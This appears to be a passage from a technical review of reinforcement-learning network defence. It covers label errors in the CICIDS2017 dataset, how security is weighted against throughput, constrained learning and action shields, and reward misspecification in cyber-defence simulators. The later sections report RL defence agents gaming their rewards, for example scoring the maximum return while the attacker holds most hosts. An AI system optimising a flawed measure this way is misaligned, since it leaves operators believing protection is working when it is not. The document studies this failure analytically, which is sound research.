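On clean data the DQN is the least accurate of the four, with about four times as many errors as the deep network. Even its accuracy may overstate how well it detects attacks. If the test data had the same share of benign intervals as the training episodes, a program that called every interval benign would be right 86% of the time, only two points less than the DQN.

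Noise reverses part of the ranking. The random forest goes from almost no errors to 24.83% accuracy, while the DQN loses 17 points. A forest that flagged nearly everything as malicious would get a similar score on mostly benign data, so the noise may have pushed benign flows across the trees' sharp thresholds. These results favour neural networks over trees, but the deep network stays ahead of the DQN at both noise levels.

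Random forests are not always this fragile. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained one on a corrected version of the same dataset and then altered the attack flows to evade detection. Even with changes large enough to multiply a typical alterable feature by five, the forest detected 99.8% of the altered flows. But Zaro's forest had 82 features rather than four, and the figure covers only attack flows, so it doesn't rule out trouble with noisy benign traffic. The collapse in the Jarvis-SDN test is best taken as a warning about trees that use four noisy counters.

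Mudgerikar and colleagues also ran the trained DQN on 1,000 randomly chosen malicious and benign episodes. On average, it throttled both kinds of flow at first, then blocked the malicious ones and let the benign ones through. This is sensible when evidence accumulates, but it slows the start of legitimate users' connections, and a short visit to a web page may end before the DQN treats the two kinds differently. The averages also can't show whether the DQN slowed every flow a little or blocked some completely. In this test too, with no performance goal to balance, the deep network did better than the DQN.

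The DQN has no advantage on the known attacks, so the reasons to use it are its usefulness in the controller's reward and its lower rate of false alarms for attacks kept out of training.

### What audits found in the recordings

All these figures depend on the recordings being labelled correctly. The dataset, whose full name is CICIDS2017, comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2022), describe a network in which four machines attacked ten others. Recording it over five days in July 2017 produced 50 gigabytes of packet captures and a table of 2,830,743 flows.

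Engelen and colleagues found faults at almost every stage from running the attacks to producing the table. One fault was in the handling of TCP, the protocol most internet applications use to open and close connections. A TCP connection ends when both sides have signalled that they are done, but CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first signal. The few packets that followed became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These extra flows made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset, and about half of the flows for some attacks.

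The labels were also a problem, because every flow between an attacker and a victim during a given time window counted as an attack, even if the connection failed or the attacker sent no data. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows "attempted", which removed about 9,100 flows from the attack classes. Most of the supposed web attacks were empty connections. Two-thirds of the connections from infected machines to the botnet's master had been refused, so they carried no botnet traffic.

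One of the recorded attacks, by the denial-of-service tool Hulk, did not work. Hulk is supposed to keep connections open until the server runs out of room, but the outdated version in the recording asked the server to close each one. By the corrected counts, Hulk accounts for 58% of the flows in the ten kinds of attack that Jarvis-SDN uses. Its share of the one-minute episodes may differ, but a controller can get much of its known-attack score by stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

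Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, changing more than 20% of the original traffic records, and trained a random forest on each version. The F1 score in the table has a maximum of 1 and combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flows assigned to a class that actually belong to it).

| Attack | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
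| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Hulk | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The corrected score for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page, comes from only about seven test flows and could easily be luck. Benign traffic and floods far outnumber the small classes, so overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the correction and did not reveal the problem with the data.

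High scores for a single attack can be misleading too. On the original data, the forest recognised botnet traffic partly by the packets that reset a connection, so it had learned to detect failed connections. Correcting the data hardly changed the score for Slowhttptest, but it led the forest to use the timing between packets, which a human analyst would also check.

### Further corrections and what they changed

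Rosay and colleagues found 34 miscalculated features in the original table. They also found that CICFlowMeter had misidentified the protocol of some packets and recorded parts of their headers as internet addresses. They wrote a new extraction program, ran it on the packet captures, and compared seven learning algorithms on the old and new data. The accuracy of linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that separates classes with straight boundaries, rose from 88.1% to 96.6%, and its false positive rate fell from 22.1% to 6.4%. The accuracy of the random forest, a stronger algorithm, rose only from 99.90% to 99.96%. A strong algorithm can get a near-perfect score on faulty data by learning the faults.

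*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, by Lanvin and colleagues, reports that the packet captures also contained duplicated packets, packets out of order, and unlabelled attacks. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, found that duplicates made up roughly 4% to 6% of each day's packets. They also counted about 64,000 port-scan flows on the Thursday that both the original dataset and its 2021 correction had missed.

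Repairs can introduce new errors. Pekar and Jozsa found that in the versions built with the 2021 patch, some flows contained more than 100 signals to close or reset the connection. The patched program kept updating a flow after marking it as finished. Their random forest scored highly on all five dataset versions they tested, and they warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reported many more errors in both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. They recreated the data and published the labeling program, which had not been public before. Zaro started from this release and still removed 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows, which were either exact duplicates or identical flows with different labels. Port scans shrank the most, to 7,695 distinct flows.

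On the cleaned data, Zaro's four detectors found between 99.9% and 100% of known attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Zaro calls these figures a ceiling because random splitting puts flows from the same attack session in both the training and the test set. When the detectors were trained on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested on the latest 30%, a convolutional network's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, though the random forest still detected 99.5%. The same caution applies to the 99.9% that Mudgerikar and colleagues report for trees.

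It is hard to say how much these faults affected Jarvis-SDN. Rosay and colleagues place the extraction errors in the processed table, and Mudgerikar and colleagues worked from packet captures, so they probably avoided the miscalculated features. They did not avoid the ineffective Hulk attack. Duplicates matter more for a scorer that reads only packet and byte counts, since each duplicate inflates both.

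Labels are the largest uncertainty. The captures have none, and FKIE-CAD's *CIC IDS2017*, which describes the dataset, lists labels only for the processed files. Mudgerikar and colleagues do not explain how they labelled their episodes. If they used the original labels for Thursday's traffic, the scorer earned rewards for letting port scans through.

### Choosing and maintaining the catalogue

Jarvis-SDN has not become a standard design. In a project summary, Mudgerikar and colleagues describe it as a conceptual framework with one implementation. But later controllers depend on labels in much the same way. For example, the 2026 controllers of Jamshidi and colleagues receive part of their reward for choosing the correct defensive action, which requires someone to decide first which flows are malicious.

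Whoever assembles a catalogue also has to decide how much each attack counts. Over n attacks, the score has the general form

K = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the share of attack i that the controller stops and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. By the corrected counts of Engelen and colleagues, Hulk and the distributed denial-of-service attack account for 253,592 of the 274,045 flows in Jarvis-SDN's ten kinds of attack. A controller that stops these two completely and ignores the other eight scores 93% if every flow counts equally, but 20% if every kind of attack does. Equal weights have a drawback of their own, because SQL injection, with 12 flows, then determines a tenth of the score. The safest practice is to publish the result for each attack along with the total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

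Engelen and colleagues recommend recording each kind of attack with several tools and configurations, because a detector trained on a single configuration may fail when an attacker changes the settings. They could not tell whether CICIDS2017 used one configuration of each attack tool or several.

Switching to a different dataset does not necessarily help. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) reports that researchers have also documented overlapping data in UNSW-NB15, another popular benchmark. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites an analysis of seven benchmarks that found six recurring faults, including ambiguous labels and too little variety, and linked them to poor performance in real networks.

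Some newer work addresses particular faults. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* describes MAWIFlow, a 2025 benchmark with samples from 2011 to 2021, which lets a designer train on early traffic and test on later traffic. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) describes HERA, a flow extraction program written in response to CICFlowMeter's errors. HERA's better extraction doesn't make the attacks more realistic, though, and MAWIFlow's longer time span doesn't make the labels more reliable. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still presents CICIDS2017 as a top standard and gives its size as 2.8 million flows, which is the size of the uncorrected release.

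Even a clean catalogue goes out of date. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) points out that a traffic dataset captures a network only as it was during the recording. The benign traffic needs replacing as much as the attacks do, because false alarms depend on what ordinary traffic looks like. This change can begin within days. In Zaro's results, alarm thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on earlier benign traffic gave a rate between 1.4% and 1.6% on later traffic from the same five days.

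Adding a difficult attack to the catalogue can lower a controller's score even though the controller hasn't changed, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. To deal with this, the maintainers can keep a frozen, numbered version for comparing controllers and a current version for deciding whether one is fit for use. They should keep the original packet captures and the labelling program with each version. Teams auditing CICIDS2017 could rebuild its flows only because the captures were public, and several had to reconstruct the labels by guesswork because the labelling program was missing.

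In a design like Jarvis-SDN, correcting the catalogue also means retraining the scorer on the corrected recordings and then retraining the controller with the new scorer, because the old policy still reflects the old labels.

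## Setting the weight of security against performance

Once the scorer is trained, the designer has to decide how much weight to give its output relative to throughput. In Jarvis-SDN, the designer sets this with the security weight δ, the share of the reward that comes from the security score, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in other learned defences against denial of service. A detection model estimates how severe the attack is, and the controller tries to reduce it without too much collateral damage.

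### The full reward

Mudgerikar and colleagues train the controller on

R = (1 − δ)[f₁F₁ + f₂F₂] + δD

D is the scorer's average value over all users' flows. F₁ stands for rate control and F₂ for fairness between users, and f₁ and f₂ set how much each counts. As before, a is the share of a flow's packets that the controller drops and b is the number of bytes the user sends in that second:

F₁ = average of (1 − a) × b, or −C₁ if the server is overloaded

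F₂ = average of (1 − a) × b, or −C₂ if a service agreement is broken

A service agreement guarantees each user a minimum throughput. The penalties C₁ and C₂ are larger than any throughput possible in the simulation, so the penalty for a breach outweighs any gain from extra traffic in the same second. When neither penalty applies, F₁ and F₂ both equal the average throughput.

The printed formula for F₁ compares each user's traffic with the server's limit separately, although the text refers to the server's "current load". Under the formula as printed, 50 attackers who each stay just under the limit could put almost 50 times the permitted load on the server without triggering the penalty C₁, much as in a distributed denial-of-service attack. The program may instead add the flows together.

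The condition for F₂ covers every flow, including malicious ones, so blocking an attacker completely breaks the attacker's service agreement. Suppose ten users each send 20,000 bytes a second, one of them is certainly an attacker, each agreement promises 5,000 bytes, and C₂ is 25,000. Let f₁ = f₂ = 0.5, let the scorer's penalty for malicious bytes, µ, be 1, and count only the current second. Dropping 70% of the attacker's packets raises the total score if δ is above 0.5. Dropping the remaining 30% gains 600 points of security but loses 22,100 points of performance, so it raises the total score only if δ is above about 0.97. Between those two values of δ, the attacker keeps 6,000 bytes a second, which is more than enough to guess passwords. Exempting suspected attackers from the agreements would fix this, but Mudgerikar and colleagues don't describe doing so.

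The near-absolute limits in this reward protect the server's load and the service agreements, while security has only a weight, even though the paper's title calls the framework "security-constrained". The limits weaken as δ rises because (1 − δ) multiplies both penalties. At δ = 0.99 and f₂ = 0.5, C₂ counts for 0.5% of its nominal size.

### The rate-control experiment

Mudgerikar and colleagues tested the reward in a simulation where benign and malicious users share a web server. They kept f₁ and f₂ at 0.5, trained controllers with values of δ from 0 to 0.99, and averaged each controller's actions over 1,000 episodes. Controllers trained with a higher δ throttled malicious flows more but also throttled more benign traffic by mistake. They suggest a δ above 0.8 for operators who are very cautious about security, and below 0.2 for those willing to take large risks for large rewards.

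The experiment shows which way δ pushes the controller. Mudgerikar and colleagues plot the drop levels second by second, but they don't list how much attack traffic got through or how much legitimate traffic was lost at each δ. An operator choosing between 0.8 and 0.9 would need both figures.

This same experiment also produced the controller that treated malicious and benign flows alike because its security term was the deep network's unadjusted confidence. Raising δ does not help such a controller, because in any one second it shrinks the differences in reward between the drop levels without changing which level has the highest reward.

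Jamshidi and colleagues report figures for a similar trade-off in their system. They sorted test episodes into three groups by F1 score. Average F1 rose from 0.739 in the lowest group to 0.818 in the highest, while their measure of disruption to benign traffic rose from 26.9 to 30.0 and the number of rule changes from 153 to 175. Above an F1 of about 0.80, further gains took disproportionately more effort. But they grouped episodes by outcome rather than varying a weight, so differences between the attacks may explain part of the pattern.

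### When blocking pays

A simplified calculation, which is not in the Jarvis-SDN paper, shows how δ affects a single flow. Assume that neither penalty applies and that only the current second matters. Each byte let through then earns one point for performance. For security it earns (1 − p)β − pµ points on average, where p is the scorer's probability that the flow is malicious, β is the credit for a benign byte and µ is the penalty for a malicious one. The combined value of letting a byte through is

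v = (1 − δ) + δ[(1 − p)β − pµ]

If v is positive, the controller does best by letting the whole flow through, and if v is negative, by blocking it. Setting v to zero and solving for p gives the threshold above which blocking pays:

p* = [(1 − δ) + δβ] / [δ(β + µ)]

With β = µ = 1, this simplifies to 1/(2δ). The table gives the threshold for two choices of β.

| Security weight δ | Threshold with β = 1, µ = 1 | Threshold with β = 0.2, µ = 1 |
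| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 0.833 | 0.722 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.259 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.175 |

At δ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, and no probability exceeds 1, so the controller gains nothing by blocking even a certain attack. More generally, the controller can gain from blocking only if δ is above 1/(1 + µ), which is at least 0.5 because µ is at most 1. In this simplified case, a controller with a δ below 0.2 would therefore behave as if it had no security term. As δ approaches 1, the threshold falls towards β/(β + µ), which is the scorer's threshold when it has no performance goal to balance.

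Suppose a new attack resembles ordinary traffic closely enough that the scorer gives it a p of 0.4. With β = µ = 1, the threshold never falls below 0.5, so the attack gets through at every δ. If the attacker sends 20,000 bytes in one second, the controller also receives a security bonus of 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000 points for letting them through. At δ = 0.8, its reward for that second is 0.2 × 20,000 + 0.8 × 4,000 = 7,200 points, of which 3,200 are for security. An operator who saw the security score rise during such an attack would take it as a good sign.

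Raising µ relative to β can fix this, but raising δ can't. With β = 0.2, µ = 1 and δ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.375, and the controller blocks the new attack.

### Who pays for a lower threshold

Lowering the threshold from 0.625 to 0.375 also blocks every benign flow with a p between those values. These flows look somewhat like attacks, such as those from a phone that keeps retrying an old password. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of many connected devices updating their software at once, and included such bursts in training to discourage needless blocking. If the scorer's probabilities are accurate, blocking 100 flows with a p of 0.4 stops 40 attacks and cuts off 60 legitimate flows.

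On a live network the ratio is probably much worse. About one in seven of the scorer's training episodes was malicious, and a probability learned from such data reflects that share. Suppose only one flow in 1,000 is malicious on the live network, and that malicious and harmless traffic otherwise look the same as in training. By Bayes' rule, a p of 0.625 then corresponds to a true probability of about 1%, and a p of 0.375 to about 0.4%. A controller with the lower threshold would therefore block flows that are more than 99% likely to be harmless. The designer can correct p for the real share of attacks, but this requires an estimate of that share and would also push most new attacks further below the threshold.

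A very low threshold can also make the controller block nearly all connections when they start. A scorer trained on this data has little evidence in the first second, so it should give a typical flow a p of about 0.14. That is above the threshold of about 0.06 set by β = 0.05, µ = 1 and δ = 0.99.

### Why a weight is hard to choose

The effect of δ depends on how the scores it combines are scaled. If a designer divides the security score by four, perhaps to match the range of throughput, the threshold at β = µ = 1 and δ = 0.8 rises from 0.625 to 1, and the controller stops blocking anything. Mudgerikar and colleagues call their scores normalised but don't give the scaling, so another team can't assume that 0.8 will have the same effect in its system.

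Equal steps in δ also don't raise the priority of security by equal amounts. Dividing the whole reward by (1 − δ) doesn't change which policy is best, and it shows that a point of security counts as much as δ/(1 − δ) points of performance. That ratio is 1 at δ = 0.5, 4 at 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so testing δ in steps of 0.1 covers the high end of the scale very thinly.

Security and performance scores can be made comparable by expressing both as costs. Zhan and Jin (2025), in *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks*, balance the cost of defensive actions against the performance lost to attacks. They model the problem as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses, and give a learning algorithm that converges to an approximate equilibrium under mild assumptions. This approach suits attacks that slow a system down,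 but a stolen password doesn't reduce performance, so someone would still have to assign a cost to it.

A weight also doesn't let the designer state the result they want. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should not use fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. They give a small example in which no weight works: minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below some limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the right answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. Minimising the weighted sum cos x + c sin x instead gives x = π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any c above 1, which meets the limit but makes cos x equal to 1, higher than necessary.

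The simplified blocking rule is also all-or-nothing. Suppose a flow has a p of 0.7, and an operator wants to slow it to 30% of its speed to limit the damage while more evidence comes in. With β = µ = 1, the controller lets the whole flow through if δ is below about 0.714 and blocks it if δ is above that. At the boundary, every drop level gives the same reward. In the full system, the penalties and the effects on later seconds can make a partial drop worthwhile, but the designer doesn't control its size.

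### Replacing the weight with a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning asks for the best performance among policies that keep some measured quantity within a limit. For a network controller, the problem could be to maximise throughput while letting through at most 5% of the malicious bytes in the catalogue. A common method is to let the weight change during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

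Here λ is the weight on the limited quantity, g is its current value, ε is the limit, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If the controller lets through 12% of malicious bytes, the limit is 5% and η is 10, then λ rises by 0.7. If that share later falls to 3%, λ falls by 0.2, which gives throughput more relative weight in training.

Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average well below the target, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as η, the adjustable weight brought the average to the target 15 times. It reached 84% accuracy there, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed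 weight that worked, but each additional weight requires another full training run.

This experiment used a small classifier, with no network or attacker, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a controller like Jarvis-SDN. Training with a changing weight can oscillate, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed weights are often better for objectives that are only preferences. Their point about accountability applies more readily to such a controller. Anyone can check whether a controller meets a limit of 5%, whereas lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.8 can look like routine tuning even though it relaxes the security requirement.

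A limit on an average still allows occasional bad actions. An action shield checks each action before it takes effect. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that lists the allowed actions in each state. If the policy's choice is on the list, the controller takes it. Otherwise, the controller takes an allowed action, such as the one with the highest Q value.

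*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. Shields that blocked moves with a risk above 1% or 0.1% kept violations rare. An agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. The software could calculate each move's risk because it had a model of the grid. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a poorly designed shield can make an agent too conservative by preventing it from experiencing some situations.

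### Limits in recent network controllers

Several network controllers from 2026 use hard limits, mostly on quantities that a switch or a server can measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies for dividing traffic between links. One averages 115 megabits a second but breaks its service agreement, with delays of 9.8 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. The other averages 98 megabits a second, with delays of 5.4 milliseconds, and keeps the agreement. When delay or jitter gets too high, the book's filter sends at least 55% of the traffic over the more reliable link, whatever split the policy proposes.

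The guarantees are narrow. Jia and colleagues give each group of traffic a minimum and a maximum rate, and prove that the controller's actions stay within them. They call this a "syntactic guarantee", because service agreements can still fail if the measurements are out of date or two reroutes conflict. In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026), a checking program enforces the limits before an action takes effect and marks the time step as certified. If the limits can't all be met, it marks the step as infeasible, and the guarantee does not apply. Overload can cause this, so the operator might lose the guarantee during a flood, when it is most needed.

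Jamshidi and colleagues combine a weighted reward with hard limits that protect the SDN controller from overload. When requests pile up, a filter blocks the actions that need the most work from the controller and substitutes the closest permitted one. In one recorded case, when the queue reached 41 requests, the filter rate-limited a suspicious flow instead of dropping it, and the queue fell to 39. This kept the network stable by weakening the response to the flow. In the abstract, they claim a 9.1% improvement in F1 over unconstrained learning, but in the results section they report 0.785 against 0.773 for a learner without these additions, a gain of 1.6%.

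A limit can also come from a record of past failures. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched for conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several established methods:

regret = (return of the best established method) − (return of the learned controller)

Hè and colleagues found conditions in which three controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. They compared each controller's actions with those of the better method and turned the differences into simple rules that override the controller only in risky states. The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the gap. The rules also helped in difficult conditions generated by three other tools, which the researchers had not used when writing the rules.

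This is evidence that protection built from known failures can extend to unfamiliar ones. But all the failures were losses of performance, which show up in the measurements, and an established method was available for determining what the controller should have done. An attack that nobody has recorded may not cause a measurable loss of performance, and there may be no established method for determining the correct response.

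### Why a limit on the same score has the same blind spots

A hard limit on attacks requires a way to identify which flows are attacks, and on a live network that would usually be the same scorer that supplies D. If a shield blocks every flow with a p above 0.5, the new attack with a p of 0.4 gets through, just as it did with the weighted sum. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 stops the attack but blocks the same legitimate users as before. The limit guarantees only that the controller acts on the scorer's estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

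This problem affects any shield that uses a learned estimate of danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a shield that relies on a safety critic, a model trained to predict whether the system will stay safe over the next several steps. The shield changes the proposed action just enough for the critic to rate it as safe, with a safety margin. The margin helps with small errors, but not with an attack that the critic confidently rates as safe. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on mobile phone networks, describes a shield that falls back on a past decision recorded as safe in a similar situation, so it also depends on what was recorded.

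A badly designed limit can make matters worse by letting traffic that scores well offset a known attack. Suppose the total security score must not fall below zero, with β = µ = 1. A known attack with a p of 0.9 that sends 20,000 bytes lowers the total by 16,000. The new attack with a p of 0.4 raises it by 16,000 if it sends 80,000 bytes. Their scores add up to zero, which satisfies the limit, so the controller can let both through. Benign traffic can also offset a known attack, since one user with a p of 0.05 who sends 20,000 bytes adds 18,000 points. A limit on security should therefore apply to each flow separately, or count only the malicious traffic let through, with no credit for the rest.

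Hard limits make the most sense for the attacks in the catalogue, where labels are available during testing. The designer can require that no more than, say, 5% of the traffic from each recorded attack gets through, and choose δ only among controllers that pass. There may be no controller that passes without also blocking many legitimate users, because some attacks look too much like normal traffic when measured by four counters. In that case, the designer has to measure something more about each flow or openly accept a looser limit. Ramirez and colleagues caution that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, so the designer should check the limit on recordings not used in training.

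## Checking what the reward teaches the controller to do

Whether security enters the reward as a weight or as a limit, a rise in average reward during training shows only that the controller is learning to increase the reward. The network may not be safer, because the reward may be a flawed measure of security.

### Why the training reward cannot audit itself

Hicks and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams as an example. Students who know a subject tend to pass, but students under enough pressure to pass may cheat, which raises their marks without improving their knowledge.

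In cyber defence, average reward per episode shows only how well the agent has optimised the reward function. If the function is wrong, a high average means the agent is good at the wrong task. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, gives the example of a defence that earns a high reward by locking every account. Jarvis-SDN has a similar weakness. If the scorer rates an unfamiliar attack as probably benign, the attack raises the security score as it gets through.

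To notice such a failure, someone has to measure the real objective separately. Let Ĵ be the return that the training reward gives a policy, and J its performance on the separate measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this warning sign, for an earlier policy π₁ and a later policy π₂:

Ĵ(π₂) > Ĵ(π₁), but J(π₂) < J(π₁)

Some flaws in the reward do not produce this sign. A policy may exploit a flaw from the start of training, so that J never falls, or the reward may rise while J stays flat.

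Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often true performance, J, rises and then falls. In small simulated tasks, they drew a true reward at random, built a series of increasingly distant substitutes for it, and optimised policies for each substitute with increasing strength. J rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, a pattern they call "common (albeit not universal)". Because the rewards were random and the tasks did not involve networks, the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in cyber defence.

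### Sparse and dense rewards

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested how much the form of the reward changes what a defence agent learns. Most cyber gyms use dense rewards, which give points or penalties at nearly every step for many states and actions. The frequent feedback speeds up learning, but the designer has to decide how many points each one is worth. A sparse reward gives points only in one or two situations that matter, so the designer has fewer values to set, but the agent may seldom receive feedback.

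They compared five rewards in two gyms. Yawning Titan is a simple gym, which they set up as a chain of hosts (computers) that the attacker enters at a fixed point. MiniCAGE simulates a company network. All values are per step.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no host | +1 if the attacker holds no host and is still in the user subnet |
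| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every host | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised host | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised host, −0.5 for restoring a host, −0.25 for placing a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The gym's standard reward |

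For each reward and configuration, they trained 25 agents from different random starting points and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They could not use average reward to tell which agents were best, because returns under different rewards, such as 80 under one and −650 under another, are on different scales.

### The ground-truth score

Bates and colleagues therefore read the number of compromised hosts directly from the simulator. They do this twice per step because of a flaw in how gyms keep time. In most gyms the red and blue agents take turns within a step, and the gym calculates the reward once both have moved. If the red agent takes over a host and the blue agent restores it before the step ends, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. The ground-truth score keeps the higher of the two counts:

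Score(t) = max(hosts compromised during step t, hosts compromised at its end)

In the paper's example, the attacker holds three hosts partway through a step, and the defender wins one back before the step ends. The usual score counts only the hosts held at the end, which gives 2. The ground-truth score takes the larger of the two counts, max(3, 2) = 3, and lower scores are better. The host missed by the usual score matters because an attacker who briefly controls a real machine may have time to copy its passwords.

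Yawning Titan shows how far reward and ground truth can diverge. Its red agent attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. When it moves first, even the best defender loses a host on each of those steps, so the best possible score is an average of 0.9 compromised hosts. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward achieved this by restoring a host on every step. Their average return was the maximum of 100, the same as if the attacker had never held a host. With the same turn order, agents trained with the sparse negative reward also had the maximum average return, 0.0 to one decimal place, while the attacker held an average of 9.3 hosts. They had learned to keep the attacker from taking the entire network, the only outcome their reward penalized.

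The ground-truth score also has gaps. It counts every host equally and doesn't count disruption to users. A defender that restores the same machine on every step gets the best possible score, even though the constant reinstalls would make that machine unusable. The score also needs the simulator's complete record of compromises, so Bates and colleagues intend it for testing and reward design rather than for live networks.

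### Results in Yawning Titan

The table gives average ground-truth scores for agents that could place decoys as well as scan the network and restore hosts. The first column of scores averages over networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 hosts. All the scores average over three turn orders: red first, blue first, and a random order that sometimes gives the attacker two moves in a row.

| Reward | All sizes | 2 hosts | 20 hosts | 50 hosts |
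| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 6.58 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 0.60 | 1.87 | 9.75 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 0.85 | 8.46 | 16.06 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 0.98 | 8.19 | 17.78 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 1.19 | 12.43 | 26.76 |

The two rewards that give points for a clean network are clearly ahead overall, though most of their lead comes from the larger networks. With two hosts, the complex dense reward did slightly better than the sparse positive-negative one. (The paper's breakdown by size also lists 8.73 compromised hosts for the complex dense reward in a network of five, which is impossible. The overall average of 6.21 implies a value of about 1.65 there, so the error does not seem to affect the headline.)

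Sparsity alone doesn't explain the result, since the worst reward is also sparse. As an agent with the sparse negative reward improves, it loses the whole network less often, so it gets fewer penalties to learn from. An agent with the sparse positive reward receives points early, because each episode starts with a clean network, and receives them more often as it improves. Bates and colleagues also checked whether agents learn better from positive numbers. They replaced +1 and 0 with 0 and −1, and the agents did about as well when either turn order was fixed and slightly worse when the order was random.

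*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows where this explanation fails. It compares three rewards, in Yawning Titan only. When the blue agent moved first and had no decoys, the red agent could take a host after the blue agent's move. The network was then clean at the end of a step only if the red agent did nothing, which happened 10% of the time. Because the sparse positive reward was so rarely earned, it did worse than the dense reward in networks of ten or more hosts. In the ten-host network, the attacker held an average of 3.91 hosts under the sparse reward and 1.76 under the dense reward. Once the blue agent could place decoys, the sparse reward gave a perfect score of 0 in that network.

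### Which policy is safer in MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE has 13 hosts in three subnets. The attacker starts among the users' machines and must pass through the enterprise subnet to reach the operational server. The defender has 145 possible actions. In the table, privileged access means administrator-level control of a machine. The counts in the last five rows are averages per 100-step episode.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard reward |
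| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground-truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Ground-truth score, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Privileged access, user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Privileged access, enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access, operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Hosts restored | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |

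The sparse positive reward does better by 0.12 hosts on average ground-truth score. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 1.24 to 1.34 for the sparse positive reward and 1.31 to 1.51 for the standard reward. The more important difference is where the attacker spends the episode. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward mostly confine the attacker to user machines. Agents trained with the standard reward let the attacker into the enterprise subnet and often onto the server, but almost always prevent the final disruption.

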